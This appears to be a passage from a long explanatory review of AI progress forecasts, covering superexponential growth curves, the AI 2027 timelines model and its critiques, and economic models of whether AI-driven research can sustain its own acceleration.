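where t is the year. In the continuous equation this corresponds to an e of about 1, so each doubling takes half as long as the last. The formula matched nearly two thousand years of estimates with a typical error of 7%. They gave the date of infinity an uncertainty of 5.5 years either way.

| Year | Formula | Actual population |
|---|---|---|
| 1960 | 2.8 billion | 3.0 billion |
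| 1975 | 3.6 billion | 4.1 billion |
| 1987 | 4.7 billion | 5.0 billion |
| 2000 | 6.9 billion | 6.1 billion |
| 2020 | 27 billion | 7.9 billion |
| November 2025 | 179 billion | 8.2 billion |

For more than 30 years the forecast looked too low. In 1987 the systems scientist Stuart Umpleby published a follow-up in Science titled *World Population: Still Ahead of Schedule*. Willms notes in *Doomsday, Friday November 13, 2026; Is it Really Coming?* that population was still ahead in 1994, halfway between the forecast and the doomsday it predicted. Population fell behind soon afterwards and was about 8.3 billion when the day came.

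The growth rate had departed from the formula much earlier. Under the formula, it should have risen from about 1.5% a year in the early 1960s to 3.6% by 1999. The real rate peaked at a little over 2% in the 1960s and was about 1.3% by 1999. It was below the formula's rate from the late 1970s, but population was already so far above the curve that it stayed above until the 1990s, so anyone checking only the total would have noticed the failure more than a decade late.

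The model failed because it assumed that the link between population and growth would stay the same. As people became richer, better educated and more likely to see their children survive, they chose smaller families. Women had about five children each on average in the 1960s and have a little over two now. *End of the world in 2026?*, a blog post about the model, blames its lack of any limit on resources, but food shortages were not the main reason growth slowed. Birth rates fell first in rich countries, where food was plentiful.

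The stated uncertainty of 5.5 years assumed that the formula was right, so it did not cover that possibility. Even if the formula was right, the date was less certain than it seemed. The blog post finds that the formula still fits the population data reasonably well if the date when population becomes infinite is moved to about 2100 and the exponent is changed from 0.99 to 1.17.

### Roodman's model of world output

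In *Modeling the Human Trajectory* (2020), the economist David Roodman, then at the grant-making foundation Open Philanthropy, fitted a similar equation to the output of the world economy since 10,000 BC. Over that span, growth has sped up from almost nothing per century to several per cent a year. One explanation is that a larger economy supports more people and more research, which produce ideas that make the economy larger still.

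Roodman added random shocks to the equation, so it allows for plagues, recessions and lucky inventions, and gives a range of dates instead of one. In the median case, world output becomes infinite in 2047. He did not expect infinite output, because natural resources are finite, but he thought the long record of acceleration was a reason to take the possibility of explosive growth seriously.

However, his equation fits the last half-century badly. World output has grown more slowly since the 1970s than it did in the 1960s, whereas the equation implies that growth should have kept speeding up. Like von Foerster's population curve, it fits thousands of years of history well but not the most recent decades, which are the most relevant to a forecast.

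### The AI 2027 timelines model

The best-known use of superexponential growth in AI forecasting is in the work behind *AI 2027* (Kokotajlo, Alexander and colleagues, 2025), a month-by-month scenario in which AI takes over AI research during 2027. Kokotajlo and colleagues considered 2027 the most likely year, but their median forecasts were somewhat later.

Lifland and Jurkovic (2025) explain in *Timelines Forecast* how they estimated the dates. They forecast the arrival of a "superhuman coder", an AI that can do any coding task involved in AI research 30 times as fast as a company's best engineer. The company must also be able to use 5% of its computing power to run 30 times as many copies of the AI as it has human research engineers.

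Their simpler method extends METR's trend from March 2025, starting with Claude 3.7 Sonnet's 80% time horizon of 15 minutes and a doubling time of 4.5 months. Lifland gave a 45% chance that growth would be exponential, 45% that each doubling would take 10% less time than the last, and 10% that each would take 10% more. Jurkovic's figures were 50%, 40% and 10%.

They disagreed much more about how long a time horizon a superhuman coder would need. Jurkovic's central estimate was six weeks of work. Lifland's was ten years, because he expected METR's tasks to be easier than real ones. The table shows how long the time horizon takes to reach each requirement, not counting any speedup in research from AI.

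| Growth | Six weeks of work (250 hours) | Ten years of work (20,000 hours) |
|---|---|---|
| Exponential | 45 months | 73 months |
| Each doubling 10% shorter | 29 months | 37 months |

Lifland's requirement is 80 times as long as Jurkovic's. This difference delays the forecast by more than two years under exponential growth but by only eight months under superexponential growth. The superexponential curve reaches infinity after 45 months, in December 2028, so no requirement, however long, can delay the forecast beyond that date.

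The full model also adds time for AI to become cheap and fast enough, and assumes that AI speeds up research along the way. Lifland and Jurkovic ran it thousands of times with values drawn from wide ranges. Lifland's median was August 2027. Their preferred method starts from a benchmark of AI research tasks and adds estimates of the time to close the gaps between those tasks and real work. This method gave Lifland a median of December 2028. After considering factors outside both models, he put his overall median at 2030, and Jurkovic put his at 2028.

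### Why doublings might get easier

One of the two main reasons Lifland and Jurkovic gave for shrinking doubling times was that the time horizon seemed to have grown twice as fast since 2024, though they acknowledged that this rested on few data points. Greenblatt (2025), in *My AGI timeline updates from GPT-5 (and 2025 so far)*, later found a milder acceleration, with doubling times of 210 days historically, 185 days in 2024 and 135 days in 2025. He had thought an 8-hour time horizon by August 2025 was plausible, but GPT-5 reached less than half of that.

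The second reason was that, for a person, going from one-month to two-month projects seems a smaller step than going from one-day to two-day tasks. Long projects depend heavily on planning, dividing up the work and correcting mistakes, and someone who can do these well for a month can probably do them for two. Short tasks depend more on specialised knowledge, which doesn't carry over so easily.

A third argument, which METR also made in its original paper, is that if an AI that is better than humans at tasks of every length is possible, the time horizon must grow faster than exponentially at some point before such an AI arrives. The AI's time horizon would be infinite, because there would be no task length at which it started to fail, and exponential growth never reaches infinity.

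Whether the time horizon grows faster than exponentially depends on how an AI's failures become rarer. Suppose a model has a constant chance h per hour of making a mistake it can't recover from. Its chance of completing a task of L hours is e^(−hL), and its 50% time horizon is ln 2 / h. If h halves every four months, it never reaches zero, and the time horizon keeps growing exponentially. If h instead falls by a fixed amount each month, it reaches zero on a definite date, and the time horizon becomes infinite.

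Redwood Research's *AIs can now often do massive easy-to-verify SWE tasks* argues that AI capabilities are already growing faster than exponentially on software tasks that are easy to check. On these tasks, a model can keep testing its work, noticing errors and trying again, so it can recover from most mistakes. On other tasks, poor judgement still limits models because they often don't notice their mistakes.

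An AI as good as humans would not necessarily have an infinite time horizon under METR's definition. METR's human participants failed most 16-hour tasks, so an AI that exactly matched them would have a 50% time horizon of less than 16 hours. The argument requires an AI that is considerably better than people and whose success rate stays above the threshold even on extremely long tasks.

### titotal's critique and the reply

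The most detailed criticism was *A deep critique of AI 2027’s bad timeline models*, published in June by the pseudonymous computational physicist titotal (2025). He pointed out that T/d doesn't include the starting time horizon. With the model's T and d, an AI that could do only nanosecond tasks in 2025 would still become a superhuman coder before the end of 2029. Another reader had started the simulation at 15 nanoseconds, and many runs still produced superhuman coders as early as 2026.

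titotal also fitted two superexponential curves to METR's data. One was the AI 2027 curve, with each doubling 8.4% shorter than the last. The other steepened more gently and had no date of infinity. Both had three adjustable numbers and fitted the 11 data points almost equally well, but by 2030 the first gave an infinite time horizon and the second gave a few months. The AI 2027 curve with its published values fitted the past worse than either.

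He also found the arguments that each doubling gets easier weak. A 10% reduction per doubling implies that going from one-month to two-month tasks is about 60% easier than going from one-day to two-day tasks, and nobody had measured that. He suspected that doublings get harder for AI, because it learns from examples and there are far more tutorials for short tasks than for long ones.

The forecasters replied at length in December 2025, in *Response to titotal's critique of our AI 2027 timelines*. They agreed that many curves fit the data but disputed the nanosecond example. They argued that the doubling time depends on how capable AI already is, so lowering the starting time horizon should also lengthen the first doubling.

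Their answer works mathematically. Between 15 nanoseconds and 15 minutes there are about 36 doublings. If each takes 10% less time than the last and the doubling time at 15 minutes is 4.5 months, the doubling time at 15 nanoseconds would be about 16 years, and infinity would be more than 160 years away from that point. But this also means the predicted date depends entirely on the estimates of today's doubling time and how quickly it is shrinking.

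titotal had also found that the model implied implausibly slow AI progress in the past. This turned out to come from a programming error in how the model increased AI's effect on research. Halfway to a superhuman coder, progress should have run about 1.9 times as fast as without AI, but the code made it about 3.1 times. Fixing this alone delayed the median by about nine months. All the corrections that followed from his critique and another reader's, along with some smaller improvements, moved Lifland's median in the simpler model from August 2027 to November 2029. The chance of a superhuman coder by the end of 2027 fell from about 55% to 30%.

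The forecasters nevertheless wrote that they should have given superexponential growth more than a 45% chance, mainly because of the argument about infinite time horizons. In their reply, they support this with a thought experiment about human programmers running at 100 times normal speed, who could attempt each task 100 times. If each attempt had a 2% chance of success, at least one would succeed 87% of the time. But the programmers would have to recognise which attempt had worked, which is easy only when the result is easy to check.

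### How hard each further doubling is

The AI Futures Project, the group behind AI 2027, later replaced d with what it calls the doubling difficulty growth factor. This is the progress one doubling requires, divided by the progress the previous doubling required. The model measures progress in effective compute, which is the computing power used to train a model, adjusted for improvements in algorithms. A factor of 1 gives exponential growth as long as effective compute grows exponentially. If the factor is below 1, each doubling requires less progress than the last.

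If effective compute grows steadily, the factor equals 1 − d. The original model used 0.9, and the group's median later moved to 0.92. If the first doubling takes 4.5 months, that change means the curve reaches infinity after 56 months instead of 45.

Lifland formed his view of the factor partly by estimating, from his own coding experience, how much harder longer projects felt. He made the estimates before working out what they implied. They suggested that doublings become noticeably easier only once tasks take weeks or months, whereas the original model applied the 10% reduction from 15 minutes onwards. He didn't consider his intuitions strong evidence, but there was little else to use.

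Thomas Kwa made the same complaint in a January 2026 note for METR. He accepts that there is a good argument that the time horizon will eventually become infinite, but says there is little data on how quickly doublings get easier. Changing this factor alone can move the AI Futures Project's forecast for the first fully automated coder anywhere between 2028 and 2050.

METR's time horizon estimates show how weakly they constrain it. From GPT-4 to o1, the time horizon doubled every 180 days on average, and from o1 to Claude Opus 4.6, every 102 days. The midpoints of those two periods are 3.8 doublings apart, so if doublings shortened steadily,

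(1 − d)^3.8 = 102/180

which gives a d of about 14%. But using the two ends of METR's interval for Opus 4.6 instead of 12 hours gives 6% or 18%. With a first doubling of 4 months, the time horizon would become infinite in about five and a half years at 6% and in under two years at 18%.

All three values depend on the assumption that doubling times shortened gradually. A single change of pace when reasoning models arrived would fit the same numbers, and would mean that growth has been exponential since then. The reported time horizon for GPT-6 Astra doesn't suggest that doubling times have become shorter since Opus 4.6, though it is just as uncertain.

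### How AI 2027 has fared

When the AI Futures Project first compared its scenario with events, it found that progress in 2025 had run at about 65% of the predicted pace. The group had by then moved its forecasts later, but its *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (April 2026) moved them earlier again. The update cut the assumed doubling time from 5.5 months to between 4 and 4.5. Kokotajlo's median forecast for an automated coder, an AI that a company would keep rather than all its human software engineers, moved from late 2029 to mid-2028.

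In August, *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update* (Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead, 2026) put the pace of AI progress at 70–90% of that in the AI 2027 scenario, depending on which measures were included. An automated coder would arrive in mid-2027 at 75% of the scenario's pace, and in early 2028 at 60%. The best Chinese models were only months behind, as the scenario predicted, but the predicted merger of China's AI projects had not happened. The largest error the update listed was about how much the public would care about AI.

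The August update also relied less on time horizons. Lifland and colleagues wrote that nobody knew what time horizon an automated coder would need, and that people disagreed strongly about superexponential growth. They preferred to extrapolate coding uplift, the factor by which AI speeds up programmers' work. An uplift of 1 means no speedup, so they assumed that uplift minus 1 grows exponentially.

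Kokotajlo estimated a current uplift of 2x, a doubling time of 5 months and an uplift of 20x for an automated coder. Uplift minus 1 must then grow from 1 to 19, which takes 4.2 doublings, or 21 months. Raising the required uplift to 32x adds less than four months, so the exact threshold matters much less than it does with time horizons. The starting point matters more. Kokotajlo considered 1.04x something like a lower bound for current uplift, and starting there would more than double the wait, to almost four years.

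Kokotajlo was struck that he got much the same date from extrapolating uplift, revenue and time horizons. This agreement is some evidence for the date, but he chose the inputs for all three by judgement, and the update acknowledges that the forecasters may have unconsciously favoured values that confirmed their existing views.

The forecasts changed again in November, after METR assessed Anthropic and attributed perhaps 80% of the acceleration there to AI. In *Q3.5 Timelines Update*, Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026) calculated that AI's contribution alone was making progress about 1.7 times as fast, which put reality five months ahead of the scenario. All of them now expected a "superhuman AI researcher" in 2027, unless companies or governments deliberately slowed down. They define this roughly as AI that a company would choose over a team of the world's best human researchers working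 without AI. In August, Kokotajlo, the most bullish of the group, had given a 50% chance of one before 2029.

The five-month lead applies only to how much AI speeds up AI research. METR would not have been surprised by an overall rate from 1.3 to 3 times the historical one. At the lower end of that range, AI's contribution would be much smaller than 1.7x.

AI 2027 still looks too fast on time horizons. According to Naam, its chart showed that by November 2026, AI would complete tasks that take humans months, with an 80% success rate. GPT-6 Astra's reported time horizon of a working week is far shorter, even at a 50% success rate. Naam also finds that the scenario's tasks are more than 100 times as long as those that models complete 80% of the time in OpenAI's research.

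In *Quickly, There's No Time*, Zvi agrees with the direction of the November update but puts the chance of a fully automated AI researcher in 2027 somewhat below 50%. He worries that some people are treating superintelligence in 2027 as the expected outcome rather than a possibility. He advises preparing for later dates as well, because small differences in acceleration can change the arrival date substantially.

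## When AI that improves AI can sustain its own growth

Forecasts of a superhuman AI researcher in 2027 assume that AI will help more with AI research as it gets better. That help may not be enough to sustain growth. A new coding tool might double what researchers get done and then improve no further. Progress might also stay fast only because companies keep hiring researchers and buying chips, and slow down when they stop. Growth sustains itself only if each improvement in AI adds enough research to produce the next one without more people, chips or money.

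Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues (2026), in *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement*, define "self-sustaining acceleration" as AI progress that speeds up without any growth in human labour, computing power or other outside inputs. They avoid "recursive self-improvement" as a technical term because people use it to mean different things. According to a note that two of them wrote for METR (2026), some people mean any feedback from AI to AI research, others mean feedback strong enough for faster-than-exponential growth, and others mean research with no humans involved.

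A measured rise in the pace of progress, such as the doubling METR found at Anthropic, could come from any of these. Telling them apart requires a model of how research effort turns into progress.

### The growth model

Economists usually start from a model that Charles Jones published in 1995. Let A be the level of AI technology. A common choice is algorithmic efficiency, which doubles when a company needs half as much computing power, or compute, to train a model of the same ability. Then

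growth rate of A = c × R^p × A^(−b)

where R is research effort and c is a constant. The exponent p is the gain from doing more research at once. If p is 1, twice as many researchers make progress twice as fast. If p is 0.5, they make it only 1.41 times as fast, because they duplicate each other's work. *Lossy self-improvement* argues that repetition and loss increase as a company adds agents and compute, which in this model means a low p.

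The exponent b measures how fast ideas get harder to find. If b is 0.5, the same research effort produces 29% less growth each time A doubles.

With a fixed amount of research, growth therefore keeps slowing. To keep A growing exponentially, a company has to increase R fast enough to offset the rising difficulty. If R grows at a steady rate g_R and A at a steady rate g_A, the two effects cancel when p × g_R = b × g_A, so

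g_A / g_R = p/b

This ratio is the returns to research, the number of times A doubles when cumulative research effort doubles. (When R grows exponentially, its cumulative total grows at the same rate.) If p/b is 1 and companies triple their research effort every year, A triples every year. If they stop increasing their effort, progress slows.

A one-off speed-up has a small effect in the long run. Suppose a new tool doubles research effort once. A grows faster at first, but researchers use up the easier ideas sooner, and growth gradually returns to its old rate. A ends up 2^(p/b) times as high as it would have been without the tool. If p/b is 1 and A was already tripling every year, later progress arrives only 7.6 months sooner.

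Now suppose AI does all the research. With a fixed amount of compute, a company whose AI becomes twice as efficient can run twice as many copies, so R = k × A, where k is a constant. Substituting this into the first equation gives

growth rate of A = c × k^p × A^(p − b)

*The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions* (2026) derives the same result. If p/b is above 1, the exponent p − b is positive and the growth rate increases as A rises. If p/b is 1, the growth rate doesn't depend on A, so growth is exponential. If p/b is below 1, the growth rate falls as A rises, even though AI does all the work.

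The table shows one example of each, with p set to 0.6 and a first doubling that takes 12 months.

| b | p/b | Second doubling | Fifth doubling | Tenth doubling | All ten doublings |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.4 | 1.5 | 10.4 months | 6.9 months | 3.4 months | 5.8 years |
| 0.6 | 1 | 12 months | 12 months | 12 months | 10 years |
| 0.9 | 0.67 | 14.8 months | 27.6 months | 78 months | 30 years |

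The bottom row shows why a machine able to design better machines wouldn't necessarily lead to an intelligence explosion, though the mathematician I. J. Good wrote in 1965 that it "unquestionably" would.

The middle row requires p and b to be exactly equal, which would be a coincidence. In this model, growth has been exponential in recent years because companies increased their research effort exponentially. If AI takes over the research while people, chips and budgets stay fixed, there is no particular reason to expect a constant doubling time. Extending today's doubling time through full automation therefore means assuming either that outside inputs keep growing or that p/b is very close to 1.

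The model represents better AI only as a larger number of AI workers. *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions* points out that the model therefore describes an explosion of labour, not of intelligence. AI that also became smarter might progress faster, so in this respect the model gives something like a lower bound on the speed of progress.

### Estimates of the returns to research

*Are Ideas Getting Harder to Find?* (Nicholas Bloom and colleagues, 2020) provides the best-known evidence that they are. It estimates that keeping the density of computer chips doubling every two years took about 18 times as many researchers in 2014 as in the early 1970s. Over that period, density doubled about 21 times and research effort about four times, which puts the returns to research at roughly 5.

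So b can be above zero while p/b is far above 1. If ideas are getting harder to find, a fixed team of people can't sustain exponential growth, but a growing population of AI researchers still might. More recently, according to *Does it really matter if there's an intelligence explosion?*, Luis Garicano and Alex Imas fitted an economic model to AI research and concluded that its ideas are probably getting harder to find. That makes an explosion less likely but doesn't rule it out, and how much less likely depends on the size of b relative to p.

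For software, Cunningham and colleagues cite a 2024 survey of estimation methods by Ege Erdil, Tamay Besiroglu and Anson Ho, and a 2025 report by Daniel Eth and Tom Davidson for the research organisation Forethought. Both imply that b is above zero, so better algorithms don't sustain further progress without additional feedback, such as AI doing research. It is less clear whether progress would sustain itself with that feedback. In *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?*, Whitfill and Wu (2025) write that Erdil, Besiroglu and Ho's evidence leaves it possible that p/b exceeds 1, but is imperfect and mixed across fields. In another Forethought report, Davidson and Thomas Houlden used a range of 0.4 to 3.6 for p/b, with a central value of 1.2. That range includes all three rows of the table.

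Each year, staff at leading AI companies grew two- to threefold, and the total stock of AI chips grew about 3.3-fold. Because several inputs grew together, we can't tell from these trends alone how much of the progress came from more researchers and how much from more experiments. That distinction matters a great deal if AI adds only researchers.

### Partial automation and Amdahl's law

AI still does only part of the research. Amdahl's law, named after the computer architect Gene Amdahl, gives the overall speed-up when only part of a job gets faster. If a share f of the work runs S times as fast and the rest takes as long as before, then

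overall speed-up = 1 / ((1 − f) + f/S)

With a 12x speed-up on half the work, the job takes 0.5 + 0.5/12, or about 0.54, of the original time. The overall speed-up is 1.85x.

| Share of the work that AI speeds up | Overall, if AI is 12x as fast | Overall, if AI is infinitely fast |
|---|---|---|
| 50% | 1.85x | 2x |
| 90% | 5.7x | 10x |
| 99% | 10.8x | 100x |

When AI does half the work, making it infinitely fast instead of 12 times as fast adds very little to the overall speed. Having it do more of the work adds much more.

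The human share need not stay fixed, however. *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* (2026) models a race between the two effects. A 1% rise in A makes AI research cheaper to run and also reduces the share of tasks that only humans can do, by m%. (The paper writes μ for m.)

In the extreme case of Amdahl's law, AI finishes its tasks instantly and research effort R is inversely proportional to the human-only share. If that share falls in proportion to A^−m, R rises in proportion to A^m instead of A, and growth speeds up only if m × p/b is above 1. Suppose p/b is 1.5, and a tenfold rise in A cuts the human-only share from 50% to 25%. Then m is 0.3 and the product is 0.45, well below 1. For growth to stay exponential, the same tenfold rise would have to cut the share to about 11%.

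*When Does Automating AI Research Produce Explosive Growth?* (Davidson, Halperin and colleagues, 2026) reaches a similar conclusion using a larger model of the economy, in which bottlenecks don't prevent explosive growth if automation spreads to new tasks fast enough. The disagreement is therefore partly about how quickly AI will learn the tasks it can't yet do, and progress on tasks it already does well is weak evidence of how quickly that will happen.

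AI may also improve some parts of the technology much more than others. Suppose two processes each use half the compute needed to train a model, and AI can improve only one of them. Even if that process came to need no compute, training would still take half as much as before. Some parts also have a limit on how far they can improve. For example, code that already uses half of a chip's capacity can at most double its efficiency. Cunningham and colleagues call the result a "growth spurt", in which progress accelerates while AI works through the improvements it is good at finding, then slows as the other parts become the main constraint. During the spurt, the data could look the same as the start of self-sustaining growth.

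They also consider the possibility that AI progress accelerates only in work that is easy to check, such as programming, mathematics and making algorithms more efficient. Abilities in these areas might be enough to speed up AI research, while abilities that matter more to the rest of the economy kept improving at their old pace.

### Whether more thinking can replace experiments

AI systems that do research need chips to test their ideas as well as chips to run on. Cunningham and colleagues cite an estimate by Epoch AI's Josh You that only about 10% of OpenAI's research and development compute in 2024 went to final training runs, and the rest to experiments and other runs that didn't directly produce a released model. If a company had a million AI researchers but no additional chips for experiments, most of them might be waiting for their turn to run one.

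The opposing view is that better researchers need fewer experiments because they can choose more promising ideas, design tests more carefully and learn more from small models. Sceptics answer that someone eventually has to test an idea at a large scale, and that this test gets more expensive as the leading models grow.

Economists describe this with the elasticity of substitution, σ. If wages rise by 1% relative to the price of compute, companies use σ% more compute per researcher. When σ is above 1, each input can largely replace the other. When it is below 1, a shortage of either limits the result. Whitfill and Wu work out what is needed for explosive growth if AI can fully replace human researchers but the amount of compute is fixed:

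- If σ is above 1, p/b must exceed 1, as in the simple model.
- If σ is exactly 1, p/b must exceed 1 after multiplying it by labour's share of the research input. If compute and labour each have a share of one half, p/b must exceed 2.
- If σ is below 1, research effort has a ceiling, however many AI researchers there are. Growth can then explode only if b is negative, meaning that ideas get easier to find.

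They consider a negative b fairly implausible, because a constant number of human researchers could then have produced an explosion without AI.

The estimate of σ used 27 company-years of data on OpenAI, DeepMind, Anthropic and the Chinese company DeepSeek between 2014 and 2024. Compute became much cheaper relative to researchers over this period, and the estimate was based on how much companies responded by using more compute per employee. It came to 2.58, so compute and labour looked like good substitutes.

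They then replaced the amount of research compute with the number of experiments it allowed at close to the size of the leading models. Those models were growing quickly, so each experiment needed more and more compute. The new estimate of σ was −0.10, which is impossible in theory but statistically indistinguishable from zero. If σ is zero, extra researchers are useless without extra experiments.

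The same 27 data points therefore support opposite conclusions, depending on whether useful experiments have to grow with the leading models. Whitfill and Wu don't claim to know which is right. They also had no direct data on research compute, so they assumed it was always one third of training compute, based on a report about OpenAI in 2024. This assumption especially weakens the second estimate, because it makes the number of large experiments constant. You's later estimate that final training runs were a small minority of OpenAI's compute that year gives another reason to distrust the ratio. A wrong ratio wouldn't bias the estimates if it was equally wrong for every company and year, but nobody outside the companies can check that.

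Compute can also limit how much an algorithm helps after it has been discovered. Hans Gundlach and colleagues found in 2025 that recent algorithms improved efficiency by about 2.5x a year for the largest models, but by only 1.5x for small ones. If many improvements work only at a large scale, better algorithms will help less once companies stop making their training runs larger. But Cunningham and colleagues point out that researchers may have developed such algorithms because they expected more compute every year. If compute stopped growing, researchers would have a reason to look for improvements that don't need more of it.

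METR tested directly how much progress extra spending on AI researchers buys. In *Expenditure horizon* (July 2026), Cunningham and others had AI agents try to speed up the training of NanoGPT, a small language model. The agents found improvements cheaply at first, but their progress roughly stopped after a few thousand dollars per run. People kept finding improvements for around $2,500 per 1% gain in speed. This suggests that running more copies of the same AI soon brings very little further progress. However, the agents' progress curve comes from a single run on one task, and a more capable model might find improvements that these agents missed.

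### The time between generations

In differential equations like the one above, each improvement feeds back into research immediately. In practice, a company usually has to train and test a new model before the model can do any research.

Suppose a generation of AI takes three months of research and three months of training. If AI makes the research ten times as fast, a generation takes 3.3 months instead of six. By Amdahl's law, even instant research would only double the number of generations per year, because training would still take three months.

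Growth can be faster than exponential even with a fixed delay between generations. If successive generations came three months apart and were 2, 4 and 8 times as capable as the ones before them, the doubling time would keep shrinking. But *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions* shows that growth can reach infinity on a definite date only if the time between generations shrinks rapidly towards zero. A period of faster-than-exponential growth would therefore probably end when companies could no longer shorten that time. Some improvements, such as more efficient software for running an existing model, avoid most of the wait because they increase the number of AI researchers without a new training run.

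### Cunningham and colleagues' calculation

Cunningham, an economist at METR, and his eight co-authors tried to calculate whether today's feedback is strong enough for self-sustaining acceleration. They use the Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI) to measure ability and multiply three quantities:

returns to research × proportional gain in research effort per ECI point × ECI points gained per unit rise in ln A

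If the product is above 1, growth accelerates without more people or compute.

To calculate the returns to research, they use an estimate that algorithmic efficiency triples every year. Researchers and experiment compute also roughly tripled each year, so the ratio of growth rates, ln 3 / ln 3, is 1.

For the last quantity, they use the relationship between training compute and ECI scores. A model gains about 6.5 points when its training compute rises by a factor of e (2.72), or about 4.5 points per doubling. They assume that better algorithms raise the score as much as an equivalent increase in compute.

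The threshold for the middle quantity is then 1/6.5, or about 0.15. One more ECI point requires algorithms roughly 15% more efficient, and with returns to research of 1, that makes further progress roughly 15% harder. Growth slows unless the better model also adds about 15% to research effort. For example, Claude Opus 4.8 scores one point more than Claude Opus 4.7, so Anthropic would have met the condition if switching to the newer model had made its research 15% more productive.

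To estimate the actual gain, Cunningham and colleagues compare Opus 4.8 with Claude 3.7 Sonnet, which was released in February 2025 and scores 16 points lower. They assume that AI gave engineers no clear speed-up at the start of that period and a 4x speed-up by the end, a figure reported by Anthropic's staff. The sixteenth root of 4 is 1.09, so each point added about 9% to engineers' speed. They conclude that the loops are "not currently strong enough" for self-sustaining acceleration but seem to be strengthening.

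With these values the product is about 0.56, a little over half of what is needed. That is close enough that other reasonable inputs could change the answer. Estimates of growth in algorithmic efficiency that cover every stage of training range up to 10x a year, and METR's survey of technical workers found gains of 1.4x to 2x, not 4x. The table gives the product for these values.

| Total gain in research effort over the 16 points | Algorithmic efficiency grows 3x a year | Algorithmic efficiency grows 10x a year |
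|---|---|---|
| 1.4x | 0.14 | 0.29 |
| 2x | 0.28 | 0.59 |
| 4x | 0.56 | 1.18 |

Only the most favourable combination exceeds 1, and it is probably too generous. Cunningham and colleagues consider the 4x figure very likely an overestimate. It also covers only engineers' own work, which is just part of research. If that work made up half the total, Amdahl's law would reduce 4x to 1.6x, and the product in the 3x column would fall to 0.19. The right-hand column assumes that research effort only tripled each year. If it grew faster, the returns to research would be lower.

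However, the 9% is an average over more than a year, and recent models may have added much more per point than earlier ones. If research effort doubled over the first 12 points and doubled again over the last four, the total gain would still be 4x, but each of the last four points would have added about 19%, which is above the threshold. Cunningham and colleagues believe the gain per point has been rising, so they don't rule out self-sustaining acceleration in the near future.

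Cunningham and colleagues also calculate the gain per point in a second way. Older estimates imply that one ECI point is worth about as much to a company as running 15–30% more copies of its AI. The effect on total research effort is that percentage multiplied by the share of research spending that goes on running AI researchers. The share would have to be about half to reach the threshold if a point is worth 30%, and slightly more than the whole budget if it is worth 15%. AI companies don't publish this share. OpenAI reported in July 2026 that the proportion of its research compute used to run coding models internally had grown 100-fold in six months, but Cunningham and colleagues think such spending is still low compared with spending on staff and experiments.

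Naam, in *Where's the "intelligence explosion"?*, puts the loop much further from the threshold. He expects AI to improve itself autonomously at some point, but writes that the loop would have to be "roughly 5–10× stronger" to sustain itself. In Cunningham and colleagues' terms, that is a product of between 0.1 and 0.2, which corresponds to a total gain in research effort of 1.3x to 1.6x over the 16 points if their other values are unchanged. Someone who accepts their method could therefore reach Naam's figure just by discounting the 4x that Anthropic's staff reported. Naam acknowledges that forecasters have repeatedly underestimated AI and that he could be doing the same.

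In their note for METR, Cunningham and Whitfill call the calculation "very loose" and a first draft. They don't find overwhelming evidence for any particular bottleneck, and they can't rule out a long and rapid acceleration. The calculation is more useful for showing which inputs matter than for judging whether the threshold is near.

### Feedback through revenue

The calculation leaves out the effect of revenue. Better AI brings in more revenue, which pays for more chips and data, which produce better AI. These loops add to the research loop. In Cunningham and colleagues' model, if the research loop had a strength of 0.56 and the revenue loops added 0.5, the total would be 1.06 and growth would accelerate, even though neither would be strong enough alone.

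Davidson and colleagues simulated an economy with both kinds of feedback loop. When they fully automated software research and 5% of the work in other sectors, output became infinite within six years. The simulation shows how strongly the loops can reinforce each other, but it assumes full automation of software research, which is the part most in doubt.

Feedback through revenue is slower because companies have to build data centres and chip factories. Local opposition led to the cancellation of at least 20 American data centre projects in the first three months of 2026. Investors also fund much of the current spending because they expect future revenue, so compute could stop growing if they lost confidence, even if AI was still improving. *Iron Makes Iron* reports a similar objection to METR's findings at Anthropic. Some critics think the company's models are improving mainly because its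 spending on compute is growing even faster, in which case the improvement depends on that spending continuing.

### What needs to be measured

Several of the most important inputs are figures that AI companies have or could collect. The table lists what is missing.

| Quantity | Why it matters | What is known |
|---|---|---|
| Growth in algorithmic efficiency | Needed for the returns to research | Estimates range from 1.5x a year for small models to 10x when they cover every stage of training; the training compute of models since 2024 is uncertain |
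| Research spending on staff, experiments and running AI | Shows how fast total research effort is growing | Rough figures for staff and chips; almost none for running AI |
| Gain in research effort from a better model | Decides whether each ECI point adds 15% | Mostly staff surveys |
| How far labour can replace experiment compute | Decides whether fixed compute stops the loop | Estimates of σ from about 0 to 2.58 |
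| Share of research tasks that only humans can do, and how fast it shrinks | Sets the limit from Amdahl's law | Descriptions of AI's strengths and weaknesses, but no agreed scale |

More years of the same trends may not show whether AI can sustain its own growth, because staff, compute and AI's abilities have all been rising together, which makes their effects hard to separate. In *The software intelligence explosion debate needs experiments*, Anson Ho and Parker Whitfill argue for experiments. A company could randomly give some teams more researchers and others more compute, and compare their progress. It could also randomly assign older and newer models to measure the gain from a few ECI points directly.

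Such trials would be expensive, so Cunningham and colleagues suggest instead asking research managers how much more progress they would make with twice the researchers, twice the compute, and both. If managers expected little from doubling only the researchers but a great deal from doubling both, that would suggest experiment compute is the bottleneck.

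## How much AI speeds up research work

AI can speed up research through a series of steps: researchers use AI agents, the agents complete some of their tasks, the researchers get more done, and better models arrive sooner. A large change at one step can produce only a small change at the next. For example, an agent can run all day without completing its task, and a researcher who writes code in half the time may then wait longer for chips to test it on.

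Most published evidence covers the first two steps. The most complete figures come from two reports OpenAI released in September and November 2026.

### Time spent running agents

Until June 2026, OpenAI's agents ran for fewer hours than its research staff worked. By mid-August, OpenAI counted 3.1 agent-workdays (eight hours of running time each) for every human workday. Infobae's *OpenAI reveló que sus agentes de inteligencia artificial ya completan casi la* (2026) reports that each researcher ran 5.7 agent-workdays per calendar day in October, 11 times as much as in May. *ИИ-агенты OpenAI уже самостоятельно выполняют 46% коротких исследовательских задач* adds that by mid-October more than two-thirds of researchers were running at least four agents at once, and more than 10% were running at least 16.

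Running time includes failed attempts and work that nobody ends up using, so 5.7 agent-workdays can't be counted as 5.7 extra days of research. Growth rates are even less informative. The Free Press Journal's *OpenAI Says Its Team Relies on AI Coding Agents* reports a 124-fold rise in agent use since December for the typical research employee, who had hardly used agents before then.

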